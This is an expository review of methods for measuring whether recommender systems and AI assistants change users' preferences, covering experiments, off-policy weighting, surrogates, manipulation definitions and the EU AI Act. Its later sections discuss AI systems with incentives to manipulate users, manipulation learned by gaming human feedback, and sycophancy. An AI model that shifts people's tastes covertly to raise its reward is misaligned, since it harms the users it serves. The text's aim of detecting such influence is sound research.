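They also told some participants that the recommender was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. Among these participants, the gap between the high and low groups fell to 0.25 points and was no longer significant. They conclude that people discount a system they consider unreliable. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

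The effect appeared again with a real recommender and different material. In the second experiment, 197 people watched programmes chosen by a system trained on the first experiment's ratings. Some saw the system's true prediction, some saw one that was 1.5 points too high or too low, and some saw none. On average, people who saw the high number rated the programme 0.40 points above the true prediction, and people who saw the low number rated it 0.12 points below, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes with predictions shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. Their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of shift.

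These experiments show that a system can appear to learn about a user when it is partly measuring its own influence. Suppose a system predicts 4.5 for a film that a user would otherwise rate 3. If her rating shifts at the rate found for jokes, she will give it about 3.5. The system's error then appears to be 1.0 instead of 1.5, and it records a liking for such films that she may not have. The experiments measured ratings within minutes, so they don't show whether anyone's taste changed or whether the effect lasted.

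Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that this approach is "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies between users and between items. It also found that some ways of displaying predictions reduce the bias. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues' *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* also examines how the design of rating displays could reduce it. A study of preference change could avoid the problem by hiding the system's predictions until people have given their own ratings.

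### What a common feed would show

Suppose the app had given both groups the same feed for two weeks after the sleep-reminder campaign, choosing videos without using anyone's history. This would be a post-period test that also removes personalization. The table shows the gap we would expect between the boosted and control groups under each explanation.

| Explanation | When the common feed starts | Over the following days |
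|---|---|---|
| Changed taste | The boosted group watches more of certain kinds of video, such as celebrity clips or games, at any hour | The gap may narrow slowly, since both groups now see the same videos |
| Better-informed system | The gap disappears at once | It stays away until personalization resumes, then returns if the app kept its records |
| Novelty | There is little or no gap if the interest has already worn off | Any remaining gap soon disappears |
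| Habit | The boosted group uses the app more late at night, whatever it shows | The gap shrinks as people's routines change |

More than one explanation could be true at once. Better recommendations might keep someone up late for a week, and she might then keep staying up out of habit. Part of the gap would disappear as soon as the common feed started, and the size of that drop would estimate the system's contribution.

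The existing sample of 200,000 people would have been large enough for a useful test. If late-night use varied as much as it did in the first week after the campaign, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap about 40% as large as the one Luo and colleagues measured that week. The app had assigned a tenth of its registered users to the boosted group, so it could have tested many more people and detected a much smaller gap.

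## Can brief random variation reveal slow, cumulative change?

The sleep reminder was a single clip, whereas most tastes form over months and thousands of videos. A common feed would reveal such a change only if two groups had been shown different videos over those months. Exploration traffic rarely produces groups like that, because the system makes a new random draw for every slot. An analyst could instead search the logs for people who happened to see roughly what another policy would have shown them, and give those people more weight. This works for short sequences, but as sequences get longer, the logs soon contain too few such people.

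### How the weights multiply

Suppose an app picks each video at random and shows cooking clips 20% of the time. An analyst wants to know how people's tastes would develop if the share were 40%. A cooking clip then has an importance weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and any other clip has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. To evaluate a sequence of *T* showings, the analyst multiplies the weights:

$$w_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

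Someone who saw three cooking clips in five showings has a weight of 2³ × 0.75² = 4.5.

The average weight is always one, but the weights spread out as the sequence gets longer. For one showing, the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.75² = 1.25. For *T* independent showings, it is 1.25 to the power *T*. Dividing the number of users by this figure gives a rough effective sample size, meaning the number of users on the new policy itself who would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows the effective sample size for a million users, with a much smaller change in policy for comparison.

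| Showings in the sequence | Cooking share rises from 20% to 40% | Cooking share rises from 20% to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 998,000 |
| 10 | 107,000 | 975,000 |
| 30 | 1,240 | 928,000 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 779,000 |

On the app that ran the sleep reminders, a typical user gets through 100 videos in less than half an hour.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem after the horizon, the number of successive decisions over which an analyst measures an effect. After 100 showings, only three or four people in a million would have seen 40 or more cooking clips by chance. Each would have a weight of at least 35,000, compared with about 0.0001 for a typical user. Clipping the large weights would discard the people whose histories resemble the new policy. Ignoring the order of the clips also doesn't help, because the weight in this example already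 depends only on how many cooking clips a person saw.

Weighting cannot estimate the effects of sequences that the system never produces. If the app has a rule against showing two cooking clips in a row, its logs may contain plenty of cooking clips but no information about runs of five. Other sequences are allowed but so unlikely that they never occur. Suppose a tenth of the random pool is cooking clips in the app that fills one slot in a hundred at random. A football fan whose ordinary slots never contain cooking then has a one in a thousand chance of getting a cooking clip in any given slot, and a one in 10³⁰ chance of getting ten in a row.

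### Randomizing showings or people

The *unit of randomization* is whatever the system randomly assigns, such as a single showing or a person. When an app draws every showing separately, everyone ends up with much the same mixture over time. If each showing has a 20% chance of being a cooking clip, 95% of people would get between 12% and 28% cooking clips in their first 100 showings. After 10,000 showings, which is less than a month of typical use, the range would be 19.2% to 20.8%, and nobody would have experienced anything like a 40% share.

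As in an interleaved test, the small differences that remain carry little information. After 10,000 showings, the half of users who got the most cooking clips would have seen about 64 more on average than the other half. If the app had instead kept one half at 20% cooking clips and the other at 40%, the difference would have been 2,000. If the effect on taste is proportional to the number of clips, the first comparison needs nearly 1,000 times as many people as the second to detect it. And if people develop a taste for cooking only when it fills more than 30% of their feed, the first comparison cannot detect the effect, however many people it includes.

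This is why Google and LinkedIn kept some users on the same ad setting for months. The Bing experiment drew a new setting for every page, so it could measure only immediate responses.

### When both groups train the same model

Assigning each person to a single policy gives the groups distinct histories, but the groups can still affect each other if the recommender trains one model on everyone's data. What the model learns from the treated group then also changes the control group's recommendations.

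*Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) showed this at Amazon. The search engine ranks a product partly by how often earlier shoppers clicked on it after the same query, and it normally pools those clicks across all versions of the ranking. The team tested giving new products more exposure so that the engine could learn which ones were good. When they randomized by user, purchases changed by −0.02% (95% confidence interval −0.21% to 0.17%). Once treated shoppers had clicked on a good new product, it rose in the control group's results too, so both groups benefited.

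The team ran a second test that randomized by query. Everyone who searched for "garlic press", say, got the same version, so most of what the engine learned from that query stayed within that version. This time purchases rose by 0.66% (0.28% to 1.03%).

Randomizing by query doesn't help measure taste, however. A shopper who looks for a garlic press and then for tea towels may get both versions, so her history again mixes the two. As Musgrave and colleagues note, the design cannot measure how a search affects the same person's later searches.

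*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines designs that keep people's histories separate. One design assigns whole countries, which limits the problem because people mostly watch the same things as others in their country. In a test on a large recommender, a quarter of the countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content. People in the control countries also began to consume more recent content, especially where their viewing had previously overlapped most with viewing in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues say this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence, but the pattern fits a leak through shared training data. It also shows that assignment by country does not stop the leak completely.

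Another option is to train a separate model on each group's data. A third is to divide the items as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own share of the catalogue. In simulations, all three designs reduced the bias. But a model trained on less data makes worse recommendations, and a smaller catalogue gives people fewer items they might like. Assigning countries avoids both drawbacks but gives a less precise estimate.

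Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for an algorithm that never explores. On its own, it may settle on a poor item after a few unlucky results and recommend it forever. In an A/B test with shared data, it performs better than its competitor because it learns from the competitor's exploration without having to show poor items itself. They suggest gradually giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If overall performance then falls, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

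In a study of taste, a shared model would make the two groups' histories more alike. Suppose the treated group gets 40% cooking clips and the control group is meant to get 20%, but the model learns from the treated group that cooking clips do well and raises the control group's share to 26%. The difference in exposure shrinks from 20 points to 14. If taste changes in proportion to exposure, the experiment will underestimate the effect by 30%. Random probes can't prevent this, because the shared model changes what people see before the probe. Researchers could at least detect the problem by logging what each group saw.

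Even with separate models, a small treated group is still in an environment shaped by the old policy. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, call the resulting error *algorithm adaptation bias* and define it as the effect in the experiment minus the effect of a full launch. In one of their examples, a thumbnail redesign at Roblox made no significant difference in tests, but results improved after each of two launches. One possible reason is that creators updated their images once the new format was widespread. Zheng and Zhao don't report the size of the improvement, and other changes around the launches could have contributed.

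The same limit would apply to tastes, because promoting cooking clips to 1% of users would not lead many more people to make or talk about them.

### Weighting states instead of sequences

Liu and colleagues consider only a person's current state, not how she reached it, so they don't have to multiply the weights together. They illustrate this with a ring of positions and two policies, one that usually moves clockwise and one that usually moves counterclockwise. The sequences of moves soon look completely different, but over time each policy visits every position equally often. A single step's weight is therefore enough to evaluate one policy from the other's data.

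In general, the method multiplies a weight for the state by a weight for the current action:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} \cdot r(s,a)\right]$$

Here *d* is the share of time that a policy spends in state *s* over the long run, and *r* is the average reward, such as a click. Suppose people are keen on cooking 20% of the time in the logs and would be keen 40% of the time under the new policy. The state weights are 2 when people are keen and 0.75 when they aren't, the same as the action weights. If the app chooses clips without regard to keenness, the mean squared weight is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, however long the policy runs. A million logged records therefore give about as much information as 640,000 records collected under the new policy.

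Nobody has run the new policy, so the analyst has to estimate the state weights from how people move between states in the log. With the correct state weights, applying them and the action weights to today's records makes tomorrow's mix of states match today's weighted mix. Estimating the weights this way requires only single steps from the log, not long sequences.

The method assumes that the log records the state, and that the state includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. This is the main difficulty for preferences, because a person's keenness on cooking is part of *U*, which nobody observes. An analyst could use each person's full viewing history as the state, but there are as many histories as sequences, so the original problem would return. The logs must also cover every state that the new policy would produce. If nobody becomes obsessed with cooking under the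 old policy, the method cannot predict how such people would behave.

Liu and colleagues estimate average reward, so if the reward is clicks or viewing, they are estimating long-run engagement. If the reward were the response to a random probe, the same formula would estimate how much people would like cooking clips under the new policy, though they don't suggest this use. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses the same kind of weight to help find policies that earn more reward. Keeping the horizon short also limits the problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) corrects for several steps at a time but adds up rewards only within a single session. It describes the result as long-term satisfaction, but a session is too short for most changes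 in taste.

### Small changes near the current policy

Another approach is to study small policy changes, since logs remain useful for much longer when the new policy differs only slightly from the old one (see the last column of the first table). Bottou and colleagues take this idea to its limit with a method from physics. They imagine changing a setting so slowly that everyone has time to adjust, and estimate how a tiny change would shift the resulting equilibrium.

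Bottou and colleagues work this out for advertisers on Bing. If a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser 100 more clicks and cost $50 more, and the advertiser has chosen the bid sensibly, a click must be worth about 50 cents to it. Random variation in the scores reveals these extra clicks and costs. Once they know what a click is worth to each advertiser, they can calculate how all the advertisers would adjust their bids in response to a small change in the system.

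To do the same for users, Bottou and colleagues would need a rule for how users adjust. Advertisers plausibly maximize profit, but there is no equally simple rule for how someone acquires a taste. They say that finding out how users respond to ad quality would take carefully designed experiments, and that the programme "has not yet been fully realized". The responses they have in mind, willingness to visit the site and click on ads, are forms of engagement.

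Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) don't use such a rule in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*. Their system estimates the long-term effect of late deliveries on customers of Uber's food delivery service. They assume that a customer's hidden state, which may include beliefs and preferences, changes after each order. Because nobody observes this state, general off-policy methods would run into the curse of horizon.

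For each order, the system adds up an outcome, such as the customer's later orders, over a fixed period. It then compares the totals after late and punctual deliveries, weighting each order by the inverse of the estimated probability that its delivery would be late or punctual, whichever occurred. It gives each order one weight and never multiplies the weights together. Single weights are enough to measure the effect of a slight rise in the rate of delays, because such a rise is very unlikely to affect two of a customer's orders close together. The total effect is then the sum of the effects of single delays.

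The method assumes that delays are effectively random among orders with the same recorded characteristics, that any lasting effect works through the hidden state, and that the effects of a delay fade with time. Qiu and colleagues keep Uber's results confidential but report a test in a simulated market, where the method correctly predicted the outcomes of long experiments. The simulation also illustrates why the method is limited to small changes. One delay may cut a customer's tendency to order by 30%, and a second in a row may cut it to less than half its original level, so a large rise in delays could do more harm than the sum of single delays implies.

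The treatment-and-probe design for exploration logs estimates a similar quantity, the effect of one random cooking clip on later responses to random cooking clips. Adding up such effects would measure a change in preference and not just engagement, although Qiu and colleagues do not propose it. The total can be substantial even when the effect of one clip is far too small to notice. Suppose one clip raises a person's click rate on random cooking clips by 0.01 percentage points, and the effect halves every month. If the person watches 400 videos a day and the share of cooking clips rises from 20% to 21%, they would see four more cooking clips a day, and their click rate would eventually settle about 1.7 percentage points higher.

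Measuring it would be difficult but possible for a large platform. At a click rate near 5%, an effect of 0.01 percentage points would take about 86 million independent cooking probes in each group to reach three standard errors, with the probes collected soon after the first clip. The analyst would also have to track how quickly the effect fades, because the long-run total depends on that rate. An effect that took a year to fade would require a year of probes, and a permanent one would break the method's third assumption. The result would apply only to a slight increase in cooking clips. Brief random variation can reveal slow change in principle, provided that small effects add up and eventually fade.

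### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Companies more often use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. In the usual method, the *surrogate index*, analysts use past data to learn how early behaviour predicts a later outcome, then apply the prediction to both groups in a short experiment. Suppose that, in past data, people watched 0.3 more hours in the sixth month for each additional clip they finished in the first week. If a new ranker leads people to finish two more clips in the first week, the index predicts a gain of 0.6 hours in the sixth month.

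*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions: the short experiment must be properly randomized, and surrogacy and comparability must hold. *Surrogacy* means that, once we know a person's early behaviour and background, also knowing which version they had does not improve our prediction of the later outcome. *Comparability* means that early and later behaviour are related in the same way in the past data and in the new experiment.

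Slow changes in taste are likely to violate surrogacy. If the new ranker slowly builds a taste for sensational stories, the first week's clicks may show little sign of it. The treatment also usually continues, and as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes, it can keep affecting people after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users worked harder at refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An index that treated early searches as a good sign would probably have predicted that they would come back more often.

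Past data can mislead in other ways too. People with more free time use a platform more both this week and next year, which makes early use look more influential than it is. In Pandora's long experiment on the number of ads, various methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Two organizations at the workshop did report that their surrogates usually led to the same launch decisions as the true long-term outcomes, but participants still concluded that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

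Researchers at Spotify and Cornell have relaxed the surrogacy assumption. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, divide the expected long-term outcome into two parts:

$$q(x,a,s) = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

The first part, *g*, is what the early responses *s* can predict. The second, *h*, is any further effect of the recommendation *a*, which surrogacy would set to zero. Their estimator resembles the doubly robust one:

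$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(s_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat h(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big) + \hat h(x_i,\pi)\right]$$

It differs mainly in weighting early responses instead of recommendations. Suppose 10% of people stream something in the first week under the old policy and 20% would under the new one. Everyone who streamed gets a weight of 2 and everyone else gets about 0.89, however differently the two policies choose playlists. This greatly reduces the noise. The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model of *h* correctly predicts the differences between recommendations that lead to the same early response.

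Saito and colleagues tested the estimator on three recommendation policies that Spotify ran for three weeks in May 2023, with about four million users. They predicted streaming in the third week from earlier logs and the first week's responses, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 9% to 15% larger than the new method's, and the surrogate method's was 11% to 19% larger. The improvement is consistent but modest, and three weeks is a short "long term", so the researchers suggest testing longer periods.

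The formula also covers only one recommendation and a later outcome. It avoids the product of weights by leaving out the recommendations in between. The outcome is the amount of streaming, which could rise because Spotify learned more about its listeners or because their tastes changed. Surrogate methods could predict preferences if the past data included responses to random probes months later, but those data would still lack any change in taste that no earlier policy had caused.

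### Choosing what to log and whom to assign

Firms can also collect better logs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out which items a firm should show more often to evaluate a particular policy. When the firm knows that policy and how people are likely to respond, it should favour items that the policy would show often and that people are likely to choose. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records collected by concentrating on ten promising items were as informative as 100,000 records collected by choosing items uniformly at random. Uniform randomness is safest only when the firm knows neither the policy it will evaluate nor how people will respond.

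These results concern single recommendations with immediate rewards, so they do not measure changes in users or even long-run engagement. But better logging can also slow the loss of information over a sequence. If the app in the first example had shown cooking clips 30% of the time instead of 20%, a million users' records would be about as informative as records from 248,000 users actually shown 40% after 30 showings, 9,500 after 100, and one after 300. To keep the records useful for months, the app would have to run a long experiment in which some people saw 40% cooking clips throughout.

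Google's short-video researchers used this kind of long-term assignment to test exploration itself. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, they divided both users and videos into groups, for example giving 5% of users access to 5% of the videos. This gave users separate histories and stopped videos discovered by one group from spreading to the other. Only one group's feed reserved slots for new and little-known videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group than in the other group reached each of several popularity thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive responses.

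Separate experiments tested how exploration affects users. When the researchers hid part of the catalogue for four weeks, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. In a six-week test of a ranker that explores using a form of Thompson sampling, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The researchers suggest that exploration helped people discover new interests.

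Of the measures in these studies, the number of topics comes closest to measuring preference, but it still measures engagement. People may have responded to more topics because the ranker showed them more, or because it found better videos on subjects they already liked. A post-period with random probes would have shown whether their interests had broadened.

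## Which shifts count as manipulation?

Suppose a video app has measured one user's tastes without error. In January she finished 10% of the cooking clips the app showed her at random, and in June she finishes 25%. Suppose we also know what percentage she would finish in June if she had spent those months without the app, or with a different feed. The size of the shift depends on whether we compare the 25% with her January percentage or with one of these alternatives.

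| Comparison | Cooking clips finished | Shift due to the current feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her own tastes in January | 10% | +15 points |
| Not using the app | 12% | +13 points |
| A random feed | 18% | +7 points |
| A chronological feed | 25% | none |
| The app's previous algorithm | 31% | −6 points |

She follows several cooks, so a chronological feed of the accounts she follows would have shown her as much cooking, and the previous algorithm would have shown her more. A journalist could report that her interest in cooking more than doubled, and the company could reply that its old feed would have changed her more. Both statements would be true, but neither shows that the app manipulated her.

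### Choosing the baseline

If we use her January tastes as the baseline, we don't need a comparison group, but we blame the app for every change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change even when nobody manipulates them, and that many changes are good for them.

Comparing people who use the app with people who don't probably comes closest to what most people mean by its influence. But an experiment would have to keep people off the app for months, and many of them would open a rival app instead. A random feed, which Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline in their safe-shift formula, still steers people towards whatever is most common in the catalogue. A chronological feed depends more on the user's own choices, although Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm can change whom people follow, and therefore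 what a chronological feed shows them.

Companies usually A/B test a new algorithm against the previous one. This can miss a large change that happens in small steps. If a company accepts any update that raises interest in gambling videos by less than two points, ten updates that each raise it by 1.5 points will all pass, and together they will raise it by 15.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several of these baselines, along with a competitor's recommender, and argue that choosing one involves a hidden value judgement. For example, people might become more polarized with a random feed. A company that used this feed as its baseline would be treating that much polarization as acceptable. It could at least name its baseline before seeing the results, so that it couldn't pick whichever one made its system look best.

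### An experiment close to the random baseline

The closest real test of the random baseline comes from an Indian app similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) calls it TipTop to conceal its identity. From 10 February 2023 to the end of the year, TipTop replaced the personalized feeds of a random 1% of its users, about two million people. Another 3%, about six million, kept the ordinary feed as a control group. Kalra analysed 231,814 of these people, all Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

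The replacement feed was roughly the average user's feed, rather than a uniform draw from the two million Hindi posts that appear each day. TipTop describes each user's tastes by a list of numbers and ranks posts by how well they match it. For the treated users, it replaced that list with numbers drawn at random from close to the average user's.

Kalra studied how personalization affects people's contact with "toxic" posts, many of which attack India's Muslim minority. In the first month, treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group, about 14 instead of 19. They also spent 35% less time on the app. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but were 18% more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

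Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they already like. In the model behind this conclusion, the toxic share of what someone passes on depends on the toxic share of her feed, *q*, and on her own taste, *p*:

$$s = q^{\theta}\, p^{\,1-\theta}$$

Kalra estimates θ is about 0.16. If a user's feed and taste both start at 10% toxic, halving the toxic share of her feed reduces the toxic share of her posts only to about 9%. But the model assumes that her taste, *p*, never changes, so it can't be used to test whether the feed changes people's tastes.

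The higher rate of sharing doesn't show whether users' tastes have changed either. Someone who likes to pass on one or two such posts a day will share a larger fraction of them when she sees fewer, even if her taste is the same. Responses to randomly chosen posts would be better evidence. TipTop already mixes some into its ordinary feeds, so it could compare how the two groups respond to them once the experiment is over.

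The survey is stronger evidence that personalization did not move average political attitudes far from where an average feed would have left them. But the treated users had all used the personalized feed before, and the experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. The users most interested in toxic posts also reported spending more time on other platforms, so their baseline was partly the effect of another company's algorithm.

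### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An AI tutor that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe about maths, and would be useless without that incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use this example to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. They identify incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four elements that might distinguish manipulation from other influence.

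A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so would increase its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path would run from the system's action, through the user's preferences, to the reward. Exploration data can test both steps. For example, random exposures show whether sensational clips increase people's interest in such clips, and later records can show whether that interest leads them to watch more. But the log doesn't show whether training credited the system for the later viewing. A system may also have an incentive without learning to act on it.

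Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system only if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, but they don't claim that it has a mind. They would regard a harmful clip shown by chance under an exploratory policy as accidental, even if it increased the system's reward. We can therefore learn from a random slot how a clip affects people, but not whether the system uses the clip to produce that effect.

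The ordinary slots reveal more about intent. Suppose random slots show that a clip makes new users, but not others, watch more in later weeks, and the ordinary policy shows it to new users five times as often. The system might be planning to increase later viewing, but the same pattern would appear if new users simply liked the clip. Engineers could retrain the system without credit for later viewing and check whether it still shows the clip to new users more often. This test is an inference from a definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

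Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) calls hidden influence the leading definition in the field but warns against relying on it too heavily. A guilt trip, for instance, can work on someone who knows what is happening.

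Logs do not record what users understand. A company could tell a random half of users why they are seeing a clip, then compare how tastes later change in the two groups. If the explanation removed the shift, the shift probably depended on users not knowing why they were shown the clip. Asking people whether they noticed any influence is less reliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

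Judging harm also requires a baseline, since on one account an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Exploration data can show what people would have watched otherwise, but not whether they would have been better off. People may also behave in ways they don't want to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes platforms whose design and recommendations keep people scrolling when they would prefer to leave. At first they may only leave a load of laundry undone, but over time they may lose years of their lives. If such a person finishes more and more random clips, a probe will record a growing preference, even though she would rather stop watching.

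### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
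2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the guidelines, manipulation does not have to be intentional. They include systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or by gaming human feedback, but exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

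Exploration data would help most with the third condition, because the Commission accepts evidence of how a system affects behaviour in real life. But a change in taste doesn't by itself impair anyone's ability to decide. Someone who has come to like cooking clips can choose them knowing what they are, and the change seems unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also give personalized recommendations as an example of lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have control.

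Gambling videos would make a stronger case, especially if the people affected were already vulnerable. The guidelines give more weight to harm that lasts or that people can't reverse. A post-period could show whether an increased interest in gambling lasts after the feed returns to normal.

A small average effect would not be a defence. Regulators usually judge how a typical, or "average", individual in the affected group would react, and according to the guidelines, the equivalent test in consumer law is not statistical. When manipulation is highly personalized, regulators can examine its effect on particular people. A company that experimented with a manipulative feed on its own users could not rely on the Act's exemption for research before release, because the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

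The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the ban requires each case to be assessed separately. The law firm Abreu Advogados reports in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) that an amendment published in July 2026, after the guidelines came out, adds two prohibitions to Article 5, applicable from 2 December 2026.

### What an average can hide

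Most methods for measuring preference change average over many people, so opposite changes cancel out. If a feed moves half its users one point to the left and the other half one point to the right, the average shift is zero, however many people the experiment includes.

Exposure followed a similar pattern in the TipTop experiment. Kalra divided users into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment. In the top fifth, control users viewed 38 toxic posts in a month and treated users viewed 49% fewer. In the bottom fifth, control users viewed ten and treated users viewed 13. The average fall of 27% therefore includes an increase among users whose feeds had been least toxic.

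If toxic posts do influence attitudes, the two groups' attitudes may have moved in opposite directions, and those shifts could cancel out in a survey average. Analyzing each fifth of the respondents separately would help, but each estimate would be less precise. A survey that can rule out a gap of five points or more among all its respondents can rule out only a gap of about 11 points or more within one fifth of them.

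Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 1% of users develop a strong interest in gambling videos, so that their click rate on random gambling clips rises from 5% to 25%, while everyone else stays at 5%. The overall rate rises to 5.2%. A large platform could detect that increase, but the average would be the same if everyone's click rate had risen to 5.2%.

Showing each person two random gambling clips would help distinguish these cases. If everyone's click rate had risen to 5.2%, about 0.27% of people would click on both clips. If the rise came from 1% of users, about 0.31% would click on both. The platform can run this test without knowing who the affected people are, but it needs enough random slots to test the same people twice.

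### What it costs to look closer

An analyst can divide users into subgroups, vary the amount of exposure or ask users whether they approve of how they have changed. The table shows how many people some of these checks would need in the gambling example to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Aim | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect the average rise of 0.2 points | 190,000 |
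| Tell a rise among 1% of users from a slight rise for everyone, with two clips per person | 280,000 |
| Detect the rise among the affected 1%, if the platform knows in advance who is at risk | 5,000, including 50 at risk |
| Detect lower approval in a survey, if approval falls by 20 points among the 1% | 940,000 answers |

Subgroup estimates can require little data when the effect is large and the analyst knows which people to study. For example, past gambling might identify the people at risk. The analyst has to define the group using information from before the experiment, since choosing people because their tastes changed would guarantee a finding.

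Searching without a good guess requires a much larger experiment. It takes five times as many people to estimate the effect within each fifth of users as precisely as the overall effect, and ten times as many to compare the effects in two of the fifths with the same precision. Testing all five fifths also gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the feed has no effect on anyone. Kalra registered the subgroups in advance, which makes such false alarms less of a concern.

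In a dose-response test, groups of users get different amounts of the same content, as when LinkedIn tried seven different gaps between ads. If interest in gambling rises steadily with the number of gambling clips, the clips are more likely to be the cause. The test can also show whether the effect is much stronger for people whose feeds contain a lot of gambling, who may be most at risk. Estimating a straight-line effect takes twice as many people with five evenly spaced doses as with only the lowest and highest. Using three doses to check whether only the highest has an effect takes about four and a half times as many people as comparing the two extremes.

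An ordinary random feed is a poor substitute because everyone gets roughly the same exposure over time. Kalra had this problem at TipTop, where the toxic share of treated users' feeds varied too little to estimate how exposure influences sharing. Kalra had to use the model instead.

Neither test shows whether users are glad about the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a feed reduced approval from 60% to 55% across all users, about 1,500 answers per group would be enough to detect it. At the nearly 40% response rate of Kalra's telephone surveys, that would mean calling about 3,800 people per group. If only 1% of users were affected, as in the table, it would mean calling more than two million.

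Users' approval after the fact is also ambiguous, since the change may have caused it. A man who has acquired a taste for conspiracy videos may be pleased that he found them. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but people can't easily judge a taste they don't yet have. A platform also has a commercial reason to ignore anyone who says they want to spend less time on it.

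## Do the methods work for AI assistants?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new reply to each message, so it has no catalogue to pick random items from. It may still change what people want. Someone who confides in an assistant every evening might come to prefer it to her friends, or lose patience with people who disagree with her. Almost every reply is partly random, and companies also test new models on random groups of users, but much of this randomness is hard to use to measure how people change.

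### Where the randomness is

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next token and usually draws one at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the propensity of the whole reply. Unlike many recommenders, a language model has to calculate these probabilities to choose, so storing them would take little extra computation. In the accounts described below, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Meta do not say whether they store these probabilities for live conversations.

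An analyst could use these propensities to estimate the immediate effects of wording, such as whether a reply that opens with a compliment gets more approval. However, two replies sampled from the same model tend to give much the same advice in different words, so comparing them reveals little about the effects of giving different advice.

Companies also show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists these choices among the measures in the company's live tests. An analyst would need to know how often the system shows a pair and how it picks the two models that write the answers, but OpenAI reports neither. As in interleaving, a choice shows which answer someone prefers now, but not whether either model has changed their taste.

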